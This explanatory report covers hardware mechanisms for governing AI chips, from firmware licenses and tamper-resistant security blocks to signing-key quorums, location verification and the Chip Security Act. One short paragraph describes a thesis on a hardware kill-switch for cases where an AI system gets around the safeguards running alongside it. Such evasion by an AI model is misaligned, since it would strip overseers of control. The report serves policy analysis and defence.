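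It is also sometimes practical to alter hardware in bulk. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centers. O'Gara and colleagues cite this as a form of misuse to guard against. The people running the lines did not have to defeat a license check, so the reports are little help in judging how hard that would be. But they suggest that someone will set up a factory to unlock chips if doing so is profitable enough.

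*The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* compares hardware controls to door locks, which are worth having although they do not stop every burglary. The comparison fits export controls fairly well, because every smuggled chip that stays locked is a gain. It fits a limit on frontier training less well, because a state could defeat its purpose by unlocking enough chips for one large run.

### What protects a firmware check

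Petrie's 2024 firmware design relies on several protections that chip makers already use for other purposes. Each covers a gap that another leaves open:

| Protection | What it contributes | What it cannot deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Stops the owner from installing firmware that the maker has not signed | Mistakes in firmware that the maker has signed |
| Rollback protection | Stops the owner from returning to a version older than a stored minimum | Flaws in versions that the minimum still allows |
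| Attestation | Gives the authorizer signed evidence of a chip's identity and firmware | Chips whose owners never send a report |
| Tamper evidence | Shows an inspector that someone has physically altered the chip | Chips that no inspector sees |

Suppose version 4 of a chip's firmware has no license check and version 5 adds one. Once the owner has raised the stored minimum version to 5, the chip rejects version 4, and attestation lets the authorizer confirm this before issuing a license. If the owner instead opens the chip to bypass the check, tamper evidence may allow an inspector to notice.

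If version 5 has a serious flaw, the maker can release version 6 and ask owners to raise the minimum again. Honest owners will, but smugglers have good reason not to. Petrie warns that a flawed release could remain usable indefinitely on chips whose minimum still allows it. The authorizer could refuse licenses to any chip that had not moved to version 6, but this would have no effect on a chip that no longer needed a license to run.

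In 2024, CNAS proposed a stronger arrangement, in which a hardened security module on each chip would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date. Owners could then not put off a firmware fix. But current AI chips have only some of the necessary parts, so this would require new hardware, whereas the appeal of Petrie's design was that it might need none.

A firmware check has other single points of failure, where one successful attack defeats the whole scheme. Anyone who obtained the chip maker's private signing key could make altered firmware look genuine, and a dishonest employee might do the same without stealing anything. Anyone who obtained the authorizer's private key could sign licenses for every chip. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, so that one stolen key would not be enough. That would protect the licenses, but the firmware would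 still depend on the maker's key.

The meter and the mechanism that halts the chip are also vulnerable to physical tampering. Petrie proposes that the chip measure its use in several separate ways and discard the rest of its current license if the measurements disagree. The extra meters would strengthen this check, but without secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory, it would still be trivial to defeat.

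Chip makers also did not design the existing parts to resist the chip's owner. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features, which help cloud customers share hardware safely, do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that people with physical access to a server could forge the evidence a protected system uses to prove that it is trustworthy, though the system ran on an Intel processor rather than an AI chip.

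### Preventing tampering or detecting it

O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker could defeat with the skills and money available. A tamper-resistant chip is too expensive for some of those attackers to defeat, but not for others. A tamper-evident chip lets an inspector find an alteration quickly and cheaply, but does not prevent it. A tamper-respondent chip reacts to interference, for example by erasing the keys it needs to start.

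Designers know how to protect small devices such as smart cards from tampering. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so any protective enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without leaving an opening for tampering. The enclosure would also make repairs harder. If each chip shut itself down whenever it detected interference, even rare false alarms could repeatedly interrupt training on a cluster of thousands of chips.

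Detecting alterations is an easier goal, and CNAS recommends it as the next step after early firmware licenses. Whether it is enough depends on how much the owner fears discovery. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a "minimally adversarial" setting, owners will spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid being caught. In a "covertly adversarial" setting, they will spend heavily but still want to keep the cheating secret. In an "openly adversarial" setting, they do not care whether they are caught.

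Occasional inspections might be enough to keep a typical American cloud company honest, because if inspectors found evidence of tampering, the company could lose its licenses and its supply of chips, and perhaps face criminal charges. Inspections could also deter a state that had signed a treaty and was secretly breaking it. But a smuggler with a hidden data center will never let an inspector in, and a state that has openly rejected the rules has no reason to fear being caught. Only a chip that resists alteration is useful against either of them.

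### Thousands of checks in one chip

Petrie designed the 2025 "embedded off-switch" to remove the single points of failure inside the chip. It would have thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, placed among the circuits that do the chip's ordinary work, instead of one check in firmware.

Each block would generate its own nonce, verify its own license, count down its own allowance, and stop working when the allowance reached zero.

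Stopping a block matters because each block would also do a small but essential part of the chip's work. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends data left if the first digit of the data's address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without a license, the switch would stop passing data on, and the calculation that needed the data would go wrong. The designer could put the checking circuits right next to the essential ones, so that anyone who tried to alter the checking circuits would risk damaging the essential ones.

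Defending a computer system is usually harder than attacking it, because the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that thousands of blocks would reverse this. To use the chip normally, its owner would have to get past most of the blocks, and possibly all of them, without breaking anything. Suppose that an attacker was so skilled as to get past any one block safely 999 times out of 1,000. If success with each block were independent, the chance of getting past all 10,000 would be:

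0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

That is about 1 in 22,000 for each chip, and the attacker would need thousands of working chips.

The blocks would take up little space. Most of each one would be the circuit that verifies signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie estimates that a whole block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the transistors on a chip that size.

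The design would also leave less to steal because, as with software, each chip would hold only the authorizer's public key. Taking one chip apart would not help anyone unlock the rest. The manufacturer would build the public key into the circuits, where nobody could replace it. But if an accident or an attack destroyed every copy of the matching private key, nobody could ever license those chips again. To guard against this, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the private key in several places.

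### Who the design is meant to stop

The main threat Petrie considers is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and expert knowledge of hardware that tries to unlock chips in large numbers. The aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so an occasional unlocked chip would not be a failure. If the project spent its whole budget on unlocking 10,000 chips, it could afford $100,000 for each. Nobody could expect to recover that much by renting out the chips, but an organization that wanted a frontier model for its own use might pay it.

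The more ambitious aim is to stop a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Petrie assumes that such a state might have helped design or manufacture the chips, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

Against an attacker like that, the blocks would be less independent than their number suggests. Having thousands of blocks would protect well against physical damage or alteration, which would have to succeed in each one separately. But a flaw shared by all the blocks, a stolen authorizer's key, or a hidden change made before the chip left the factory would let one successful attack defeat every block, so the 1-in-22,000 figure would no longer apply.

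Petrie has partial answers to each of these problems. A chip could contain several kinds of block, including some that did not use public-key cryptography, so that no single flaw would disable them all. Auditors could examine the final design and take apart a random sample of finished chips to check whether they matched it. Several parties could share control of the authorizer's key, and different batches of chips could use different keys, so that a theft would affect only some chips. These measures would add work to a design that is attractive because each block is simple.

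Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough. Makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found that protection against physical attacks takes extra space, power and design effort, which the proposal largely leaves out. The extra space is not a very serious problem, because blocks four times as large would still take up only 2 percent of an H100-sized chip. The design effort may be a bigger obstacle, because engineers would have to fit thousands of these circuits into a chip without slowing it down or creating new faults.

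Ansari also compares the blocks with flexHEG, which puts a single guarantee processor inside a protected enclosure. Designers can concentrate their defenses around one enclosure more easily than around thousands of exposed blocks, but the processor is again a single point of failure. The flexHEG researchers, including Petrie, who worked on both designs, are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

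Nobody appears to have publicly built Petrie's off-switch, and the 2025 paper reports no test chip. It acknowledges that leading chip designers would have to do much of the work, that new hardware usually takes years to make, and that replacing the chips already in use takes even longer. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed designing efficient hardware-enabled mechanisms and fitting them into data centers as subjects for future research.

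The April 2026 Princeton thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a hardware switch that disables or slows a GPU system when an external trusted monitor sends a signal. It is meant for cases where an AI system or other software gets around the safeguards that run alongside it. The switch could help owners stop their own machines, but it would be less useful against an unwilling owner, who could block the signal.

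### Matching the protection to the owner

Ansari's April 2026 survey is the most systematic attempt to judge how close these protections are to deployment. It rates each mechanism as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

The ratings fall as the expected attacker gets stronger. Attestation that builds on today's commercial security features is near-term, but attestation that could withstand a state that has the chip requires R&D, as do hardware off-switches. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature.

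Ansari would therefore set a different standard for each kind of owner:

| Owner | Main danger | Standard of protection |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reporting rules | Flaws in the firmware or the license check | Cheating costs more than complying |
| A well-funded private group in a country with weak enforcement | Physical attacks on selected chips | Cheating costs more than complying |
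| A state | Attacks on single chips, or hidden changes during design or manufacture | Cheating leaves evidence that others can find |

Existing features such as secure boot may be nearly enough against the company if chip makers apply them carefully. They are probably not enough against the private group, which can attack the hardware directly. Petrie's off-switch mainly targets this middle case, in which the attacker has money and skill but has to repeat the work on every chip.

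A state could break into individual chips, but Ansari thinks it implausible that even a state would do so thousands of times. The greater danger is that it would plant a weakness in the design or at the factory, so that every chip in a production run had it. That would be the hardware equivalent of cracking one copy of a program and sharing it with everyone. O'Gara and colleagues note that the complexity of modern chips makes such a change hard to find.

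Ansari's model for dealing with states is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not secretly diverting material to weapons. The agency needs only a good chance of detecting tampering, so its equipment does not have to be tamper-proof. This is a reasonable standard for an AI treaty, in which states agree to inspections, but it does not help enforce American export controls against a country that has accepted no inspections and keeps smuggled chips in a secret building.

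Even treaty proposals do not rely on a check in the chip alone. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty with commentary, reasonable assurance would probably take some combination of on-chip mechanisms, tamper-proof cameras and on-site inspectors. If the treaty's verification body judged these measures insufficient at a data center, the operator would have to switch off the chips there. Inspectors or another approved method would then confirm that the chips stayed off, which is much easier than verifying what a running chip is doing.

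## Who would sign the licenses, and whether buyers would accept it

Microsoft makes Windows, writes the contract and signs the response that activates each copy. The customer has accepted the contract and can buy a competitor's product if the terms seem unfair. The party that signs licenses for an AI chip might not have sold the chip or have any contract with its owner. *Resourced Authority* therefore treats who holds the signing key as a basic question of trust rather than a technical detail. Possible holders include a regulator, a group of representatives, and an escrow agent (a neutral party that keeps the key for others).

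### The maker, a regulator or several states

Each candidate has different weaknesses:

| Authorizer | Conflict of interest | Competence | Legal basis | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Refusals cost it sales and goodwill | Knows the chips and already runs servers | Contract of sale | Its own chips |
| National regulator | May use licenses to bargain over trade | Can investigate owners, but may lack technical staff | Export law, for chips sent abroad | Chips from companies it regulates |
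| Several states | May use their signatures to win concessions | Would probably need a new joint body | A treaty, not yet agreed | Chips from every member country |

The chip maker is the obvious choice on technical grounds, but it has a conflict of interest, so Petrie proposes that a regulator approve and sign the licenses and the maker only deliver them. If the maker were slow to deliver a license, the regulator could send the file directly to the owner, since a license works however it arrives.

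American senators have similar doubts about chip makers. Hendrix records that at the December 2026 hearing on Nvidia, Senator Tim Scott asked whether such companies could be "entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight". Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security. These were opening statements rather than findings, but they suggest that Congress would be reluctant to let Nvidia decide who gets a license. Nvidia had just announced a new compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*), so the company that wants the sale would still decide whether to turn a customer away.

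In the United States, the regulator would probably be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Tao Burga argues in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets BIS attach conditions to exports. A rule covering chips that never leave the country would probably need a different law.

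BIS is also chronically underfunded and understaffed, according to Burga, who would make chip companies prove that their security features work because BIS could not do all the testing itself. Computers could sign millions of license files a year, but officials would still have to judge the license applications.

A government can have a conflict of interest too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a legally contested 2025 arrangement that let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips to China in return for giving the US government 15 percent of the revenue. A government that earned money from chip sales, or wanted concessions in trade talks, might grant or refuse licenses for reasons unrelated to security.

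Several states signing licenses together could check one another and cover more of the world's chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that chipmakers would prefer one international standard to several national ones. But no treaty for joint signing exists, and governments would first have to agree on who gets to sign.

### Chips already sold

A maker can put a license check in the contract for a new chip, much as Microsoft puts its 30-day rule in the terms for Microsoft 365. People who already own chips haven't agreed to such a check. Petrie would prefer a law that requires them to install the new firmware or, failing that, pressure through warranties and future purchases. An American law could bind a data center in Texas, but the US government would have much less power over chips that a company in India bought last year.

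Nvidia already uses this kind of pressure to make foreign cloud companies run its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported the requirement on November 30. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers must join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Nvidia can therefore make new demands of companies that want to keep doing business with it. The rule is too recent to show how many will comply, and customers might object much more to a tool that could stop their chips than to one that monitors them.

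### One key for every chip

If all chips accept licenses signed with a single private key, anyone who steals the key can license any chip without opening it. If someone destroys every copy of the key, all the chips stop working as their existing licenses run out.

Whether the authorizer could recover from a stolen or lost signing key depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. Petrie's 2024 design stores it in firmware, so the maker could release new firmware with a new key. After a theft, honest owners would install the update, but smugglers would keep the old version and use forged licenses. After a loss, nearly everyone would want the update, and the chips could run again as long as unlicensed chips could still load new firmware.

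The 2025 design fixes the public key in the circuits, so a stolen private key would work for the life of the chips, and losing the private key would disable them permanently.

Petrie proposes encrypted backups of the keys and tight control over who can enter the buildings that hold them. Each backup protects against loss but gives a thief another target. The authorizer could also store the keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key.

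Petrie also suggests different keys for different batches of chips. If a maker divided a million chips into ten equal batches, a thief who stole one key could license only 100,000 of them. That would still be a serious failure, since 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about a month. Separate keys would also help little if the authorizer kept all ten in the same vault.

### Two signatures out of three

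A quorum, meaning a minimum number of signers, protects against both theft and loss. Petrie's 2024 paper gives the example of requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators.

Suppose regulators in three countries each hold their own private key, and every chip stores all three public keys. An owner applies to all three regulators for a license. Two approve and sign the same file, but the third has not yet replied. The chip checks the signatures, finds two valid ones, and starts work.

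If a thief steals the first regulator's key, the thief can produce only one valid signature, so the chip rejects the forged license. If a fire destroys that key instead, the other two regulators can keep the chips running. Losing another key would then leave only one signer, which is too few to issue a valid license.

In general, if a chip needs k signatures out of n, a thief has to steal k keys. Licensing stops if n − k + 1 keys are lost. The effect is easiest to see with invented odds. Assume that each key has a 1 percent chance of theft and a 1 percent chance of destruction in a given year, and that what happens to one key does not affect the others. With two signatures required out of three, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is:

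3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. Other rules protect well against one danger and badly against the other:

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign licenses | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the only key | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

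A quorum of regulators would provide less protection if their keys shared a weakness. If all three regulators bought the same model of security module, for example, one flaw in it might expose every key. A quorum also would not stop a false application that deceived all the regulators.

### When governments share the signing

A government that refuses to sign has the same effect on a chip as one that has lost its key, so the number of signatures required also determines which governments can stop other countries' chips.

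Petrie and colleagues leave open who would sign the operating licenses for flexHEG, their design with a separate guarantee processor. A license could need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the same series, examines the consequences.

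Suppose the United States, China and the European Union can each sign licenses, and any one signature is enough. A company refused by the United States could ask China or the European Union, and its chips would stop working only if all three refused. This would protect companies against a sanctions cut-off like Nayara's. But it would make the licenses useless for enforcing American export controls on China, because China could license smuggled chips itself.

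If all three must sign, Washington can stop the smuggled chips, but Beijing can also stop every American data center that uses chips of this kind. *International Security Applications* suggests that states falling behind in AI could use this "mutual veto" to press the leaders to slow down or share their technology. A leading state would therefore give up a great deal by accepting it.

If a license needs signatures from only two of the three governments, no government can block it alone, but any two could together shut down the third's chips. *International Security Applications* expects major states to insist on their own veto because of this danger. Smaller states might share one signature as a bloc.

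It also proposes a compromise for flexHEG's rules, which the chips would receive as firmware updates. Every signer would have to approve a change to the rules. Each version would expire after a set time, but a majority of signers could extend it. One state could then block a new restriction but could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Without the extension, a state that had secretly found a way around the check could disable its rivals' chips by withholding its signature and keep using its own.

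After everyone had agreed to stricter rules, a few governments might cheat by secretly extending the old rules for chips in a hidden data center. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, but would also make it easier for a small group to hold the system hostage by refusing to sign. Each government could also keep its key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the government cannot approve two conflicting versions of the rules. The details need further research.

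A government can prove that it issued a license by showing the license, but it's much harder to prove that it never issued one for a chip it has reported lost. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the equivalent problem for firmware updates and concludes that the proof would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key.

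### The H20 dispute

Even a careful system of signatures lets outsiders shut off a chip that someone else has paid for. Opponents call this a backdoor (a deliberate way around a product's security) or a kill switch (a way for an outsider to turn the product off).

Both terms came up in a 2025 dispute over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The US government blocked sales of the H20 anyway in April, then lifted the block in mid-July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips as mature. It also mentioned a call by American lawmakers for tracking features on exported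 chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* adds that the regulator invoked Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

The experts' alleged remarks are weak evidence that the H20 had a shut-off. In April 2026, Ansari still described hardware off-switches as being at the research stage. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control.

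Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) covered on August 6. Reber argues that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches, even if a government wants them. Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and he says a built-in shut-off would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He argues that features for finding or wiping a lost phone are different because they are optional software under the user's control.

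The reply's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws, and the government's access made people trust the chip less.

Clipper is a poor comparison for a chip license, because Petrie's license files would not give the authorizer access to anyone's data. It is a better comparison for the signing key, because in both cases the security of many devices depends on secrets kept elsewhere, a risk that a quorum reduces but does not remove.

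Reber also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. But a buyer would know about an openly advertised license check and could agree to it before paying. Such a check would be closer to a car that needs a new code from the dealer every week than to the parking brake, and drivers may still not want that car.

The danger to medical scanners and radar depends on which chips have the check. *International Security Applications* would restrict enforcement features to specialized AI chips and keep them off personal communication devices. That would exempt many of the products Reber lists, but not a hospital service that runs in a data center.

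### Whether buyers would turn to Chinese chips

Besides questioning Nvidia, Chinese officials sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (August 12, 2025). The notices discouraged its use most strongly for government or national security work.

The episode shows that a government may steer buyers away from American chips over a suspected shut-off, even if the maker denies it exists. It is weaker evidence of what buyers would choose for themselves, because these companies were under official pressure. China may also have had other motives, such as helping its own chip makers.

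Buyers who switched to Chinese-made chips would have lost some capabilities, at least in 2025. In a letter that Tang quotes, a group of Democratic senators said the H20 gave China capabilities that Chinese-made chips could not. That would discourage buyers from switching only as long as American chips stayed ahead.

Supporters of on-chip checks also worry about losing buyers, but they blame the existing controls. CNAS warns of a "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains, in which foreign firms drop American suppliers to escape export rules. It argues that well-designed on-chip mechanisms would reduce this risk by letting the government restrict fewer shipments.

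Which side is right depends largely on what else the buyer could get. Burga names Poland among the countries that faced no American restrictions on AI chips before January 2025. For a Polish company that can buy ordinary chips freely, a license check only adds a risk that the chips will stop working. If the government would otherwise bar the sale, a licensed chip may be the best American chip the company can get. No one knows how many buyers would switch in either case.

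### Open designs and outside audits

Petrie and colleagues would try to win buyers' trust by making flexHEG fully open source, so that any government could inspect the design. Petrie wants independent reviewers for the firmware version because chip makers may care more about low costs and satisfied customers than about security. A program could also pay researchers who find flaws and report them privately.

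There is some evidence that outsiders could find flaws in a licensing system. Researchers found flaws in the Clipper chip although it was a government project, and open designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist. But there is no finished license check to audit, so it's unknown whether foreign buyers would trust one. Buyers also couldn't learn from an audit whether the authorizer would refuse to renew a license, which would stop even a chip with no hidden flaws.

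CNAS points to Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that helps ensure they run only legitimate firmware and operating systems. Its popularity shows customers will accept hardware that restricts what they can run, at least when it also protects them from thieves, but accepting a chip that a foreign government can stop is a much bigger step.

### What a license request reveals

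Petrie's 2024 design for chip licenses requires only the chips' ID numbers, so neither the request nor the license has to mention the owner's models or data.

License requests give the authorizer information about a chip owner even if they contain only ID numbers. A company that requests licenses for 20,000 chips discloses the size of its cluster. If each license lasts 6.8 days of running time, an owner who renews every week is using the chips almost constantly, and one who renews every month is using them about a quarter of the time. A military laboratory might not want a foreign authorizer to have those figures. Giving each chip several licenses in advance would hide some of this usage pattern, but would also let the chip run longer after the authorizer refused to issue more.

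FlexHEG's supporters hope to avoid much of this by having chips check compliance themselves. The early memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) said that local checks would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. *International Security Applications*, however, predicts that governments would still have to track chips to some degree and inspect some of them, because nobody could fully trust the protections against tampering.

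The privacy argument is strongest for the simplest license, where anyone can see from the file format how little it contains. The argument weakens if the authorizer also wants to limit training, because the authorizer then needs to know what the chips are doing. Petrie and colleagues cite a prototype that tests an AI model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. The prototype is evidence that private checks are possible for one narrow task, but not that they would work for whole training runs.

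### Easier exports in return for a check

Supporters also argue that licensing could benefit chip makers and buyers. Petrie suggests that makers might accept it if it let them sell to customers they couldn't otherwise reach under export controls, possibly including some in China.

Burga proposed a version of this for countries under partial restrictions. The American rules that Burga wanted to change let a company in such a country receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without an export license. In countries where smuggling was a particular concern, Burga would lower the limit to 200 for ordinary chips and keep it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. A company that wanted 1,000 chips would then have good reason to ask for certified ones.

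The idea with the best evidence is that companies will change their products to avoid export restrictions. In 2016, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, and some advertise that they do. Nvidia also designed the H20 around export limits, which shows that a maker will change a chip to keep a market.

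Unlike encryption, which protects the customer's data from outsiders, a license check gives an outsider power over the customer. The H20 shows that a chip designed to satisfy the US government may still be unwelcome to the Chinese government. Burga would not offer the easier terms to China or Russia, because a determined state might get around the security features.

The reward also might not produce chip licenses. Under Burga's draft rule, a maker could qualify with tamper-resistant chips that either reported whether they had moved to a forbidden country or became much less useful for tasks such as training AI models. Burga expects location checks to be possible soon, using functions that advanced chips already have, while some of the other mechanisms may need years of research. A maker that wanted easier exports without frightening its customers would probably choose the location check.

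## Chips that report their location but cannot be shut off

Congress has been moving toward the same choice with the Chip Security Act, which its supporters hope to pass by the end of 2026. The bill would require exporters of AI chips to have a way to verify where the chips are. It would not require a chip to stop working if it turned up in the wrong country or stopped responding, so it includes the equivalent of a software license's check-in but not its shut-off.

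The bill is meant to catch smugglers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but the true number of chips is very uncertain because researchers have to estimate how much smuggling went undetected.

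### Measuring distance by delay

Ping-based location verification uses a chip's response time to estimate its maximum distance from a trusted server. The server, called a landmark, is at a known location. It sends the chip a message containing a nonce and starts a timer. The chip signs the message with a private key stored inside it to prove its identity, then sends back the answer. This exchange is much like a live license request, except that the server times the answer.

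No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometers a second. The message has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes t seconds:

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × t ÷ 2

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light travels through optical fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so if the whole route is fiber, the limit falls to about 1,000 km. A regulator can rely on the shorter distance only if it is sure that no part of the route used a faster medium, such as radio.

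Suppose a company in southern Malaysia has bought some chips, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. An answer in 10 milliseconds would mean the chip was within 1,500 km of Singapore. That would rule out Sanya, one of China's southernmost cities, which is about 2,000 km away, but it would not prove that the chip was in Malaysia, because it could also be in Bangkok or Ho Chi Minh City. An answer in 2 milliseconds would rule those out too, since the chip would have to be within 300 km. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip has to be within the limit for each one.

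The delay gives a maximum distance but no minimum. A busy network, an indirect cable route or slow software can hold up an answer from a chip in the next building, and an owner could also delay it on purpose. Because no answer can travel faster than light, an owner can make a chip seem farther from the landmark than it is, but not closer.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that response delay is much less precise than GPS but still precise enough to help enforce export controls. It also found that delay is harder to fake, which is its main advantage over satellite positioning. However, the delay only shows the location of whatever device holds the chip's private key, so a location check needs the chip to protect that key, just as a license check needs it to protect the record of used licenses.

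The server in Singapore could get several different results:

| Result | What it establishes | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Signed answer in 2 milliseconds | The chip is within 300 km | Its user is someone the regulator would not have approved |
| Signed answer in 10 milliseconds | The chip is within 1,500 km | It has moved to Thailand or Vietnam |
| Signed answer in 60 milliseconds | The chip is within 9,000 km | It is in China, or the network is slow |
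| No answer | Nothing about where the chip is | It is switched off, broken, disconnected or smuggled |

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that a slow answer widens the area where the chip might be but can also be a warning sign. If a chip has answered in 2 milliseconds for months and then starts taking 60, someone should investigate.

### When a chip does not answer

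A missing report is harder to interpret. A smuggler can leave a chip disconnected, but data centers also switch chips off for repairs and lose their network connections, and some keep their chips permanently isolated from the internet.

The more chips stop responding together, the stronger the reason to investigate. If a site had 10,000 chips and faults usually made 1 percent of them unreachable, the landmark would normally get no response from about 100. If another 2,400 stopped responding, as many as in the Malaysian smuggling case, an investigator would have good reason to visit. If only 20 more stopped, faults could easily be the cause.

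When contact with the server is lost, a licensed chip eventually stops, while a chip subject only to a location check keeps working and an official has to find out what happened. This is much safer for honest owners, because a server failure like Microsoft's in 2007 would produce false reports but would not stop any chips. It also hinders smugglers much less, because their chips would keep working too.

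### How the Chip Security Act changed

The idea in Congress was at first closer to a license check. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, was planning a bill that would have made it possible to track chips after sale and would have stopped them from booting if they were not properly licensed under the export controls.

The Chip Security Act, introduced that month, required location verification but not a mechanism to keep chips from starting. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Senate version. According to CSIS, advanced AI chips would have needed "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorization.

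On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0. The location check was now one option among several. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, describes the possible mechanisms as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. (An attestation here is a company's statement that it can account for its chips, rather than a signed report from a chip about its firmware.)

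In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, offered a similar text as an addition to the annual defense bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the Secretary of Commerce require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether exported chips have gone illegally to "destinations of concern", such as countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters could meet the requirement in several ways:

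- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips
- ping-based location verification using software or firmware
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

An American company that gives attestations would also have to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. That would suit a large American cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad, and a separate location check there might add little.

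Audits are a weaker substitute. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) notes that the committee's version called for "periodic" inspections but did not require them to be random or at short notice, so the owner might know when to have all the chips in place. In the Malaysian case, an annual audit before the chips left for China would have found nothing wrong, while a weekly ping would have shown a change soon after they left.

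### What the June text says about a shut-off

The June text says it does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would prevent a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Petrie's embedded off-switch would fall under both exclusions, and a license check in firmware would fall under the first.

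Under these provisions, the law does not require a shut-off, but it does not forbid one either, and it leaves the Commerce Department's other export powers intact. Burga has argued that existing law already lets the department attach conditions to exports, so a future Secretary might try to require chip licenses that way. Chip makers would probably reply that Congress had considered kill switches and chosen not to require them.

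Stronger mechanisms could come later. The Secretary would have to assess possible improvements within two years, and then annually for three more. Each assessment would cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method the Secretary thought appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. It would also have to estimate what each method would cost, whether it would slow chips down or introduce new security flaws, and how much it would cost to defeat at scale. The economics of unlocking chips depends on that last figure, which nobody has published for a license check.

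The timetable is slow. If the president signed the June text on January 1, 2027, the Secretary's first report would be due at the end of July, a proposed rule in late September, and the rule itself by January 2028. The first assessment of improvements could take until January 2029, and the Secretary would then have up to two years to require any of them, so a stronger mechanism might not become compulsory until January 2031. Rehman notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines, but also that the current ones are maximums, so officials could move faster.

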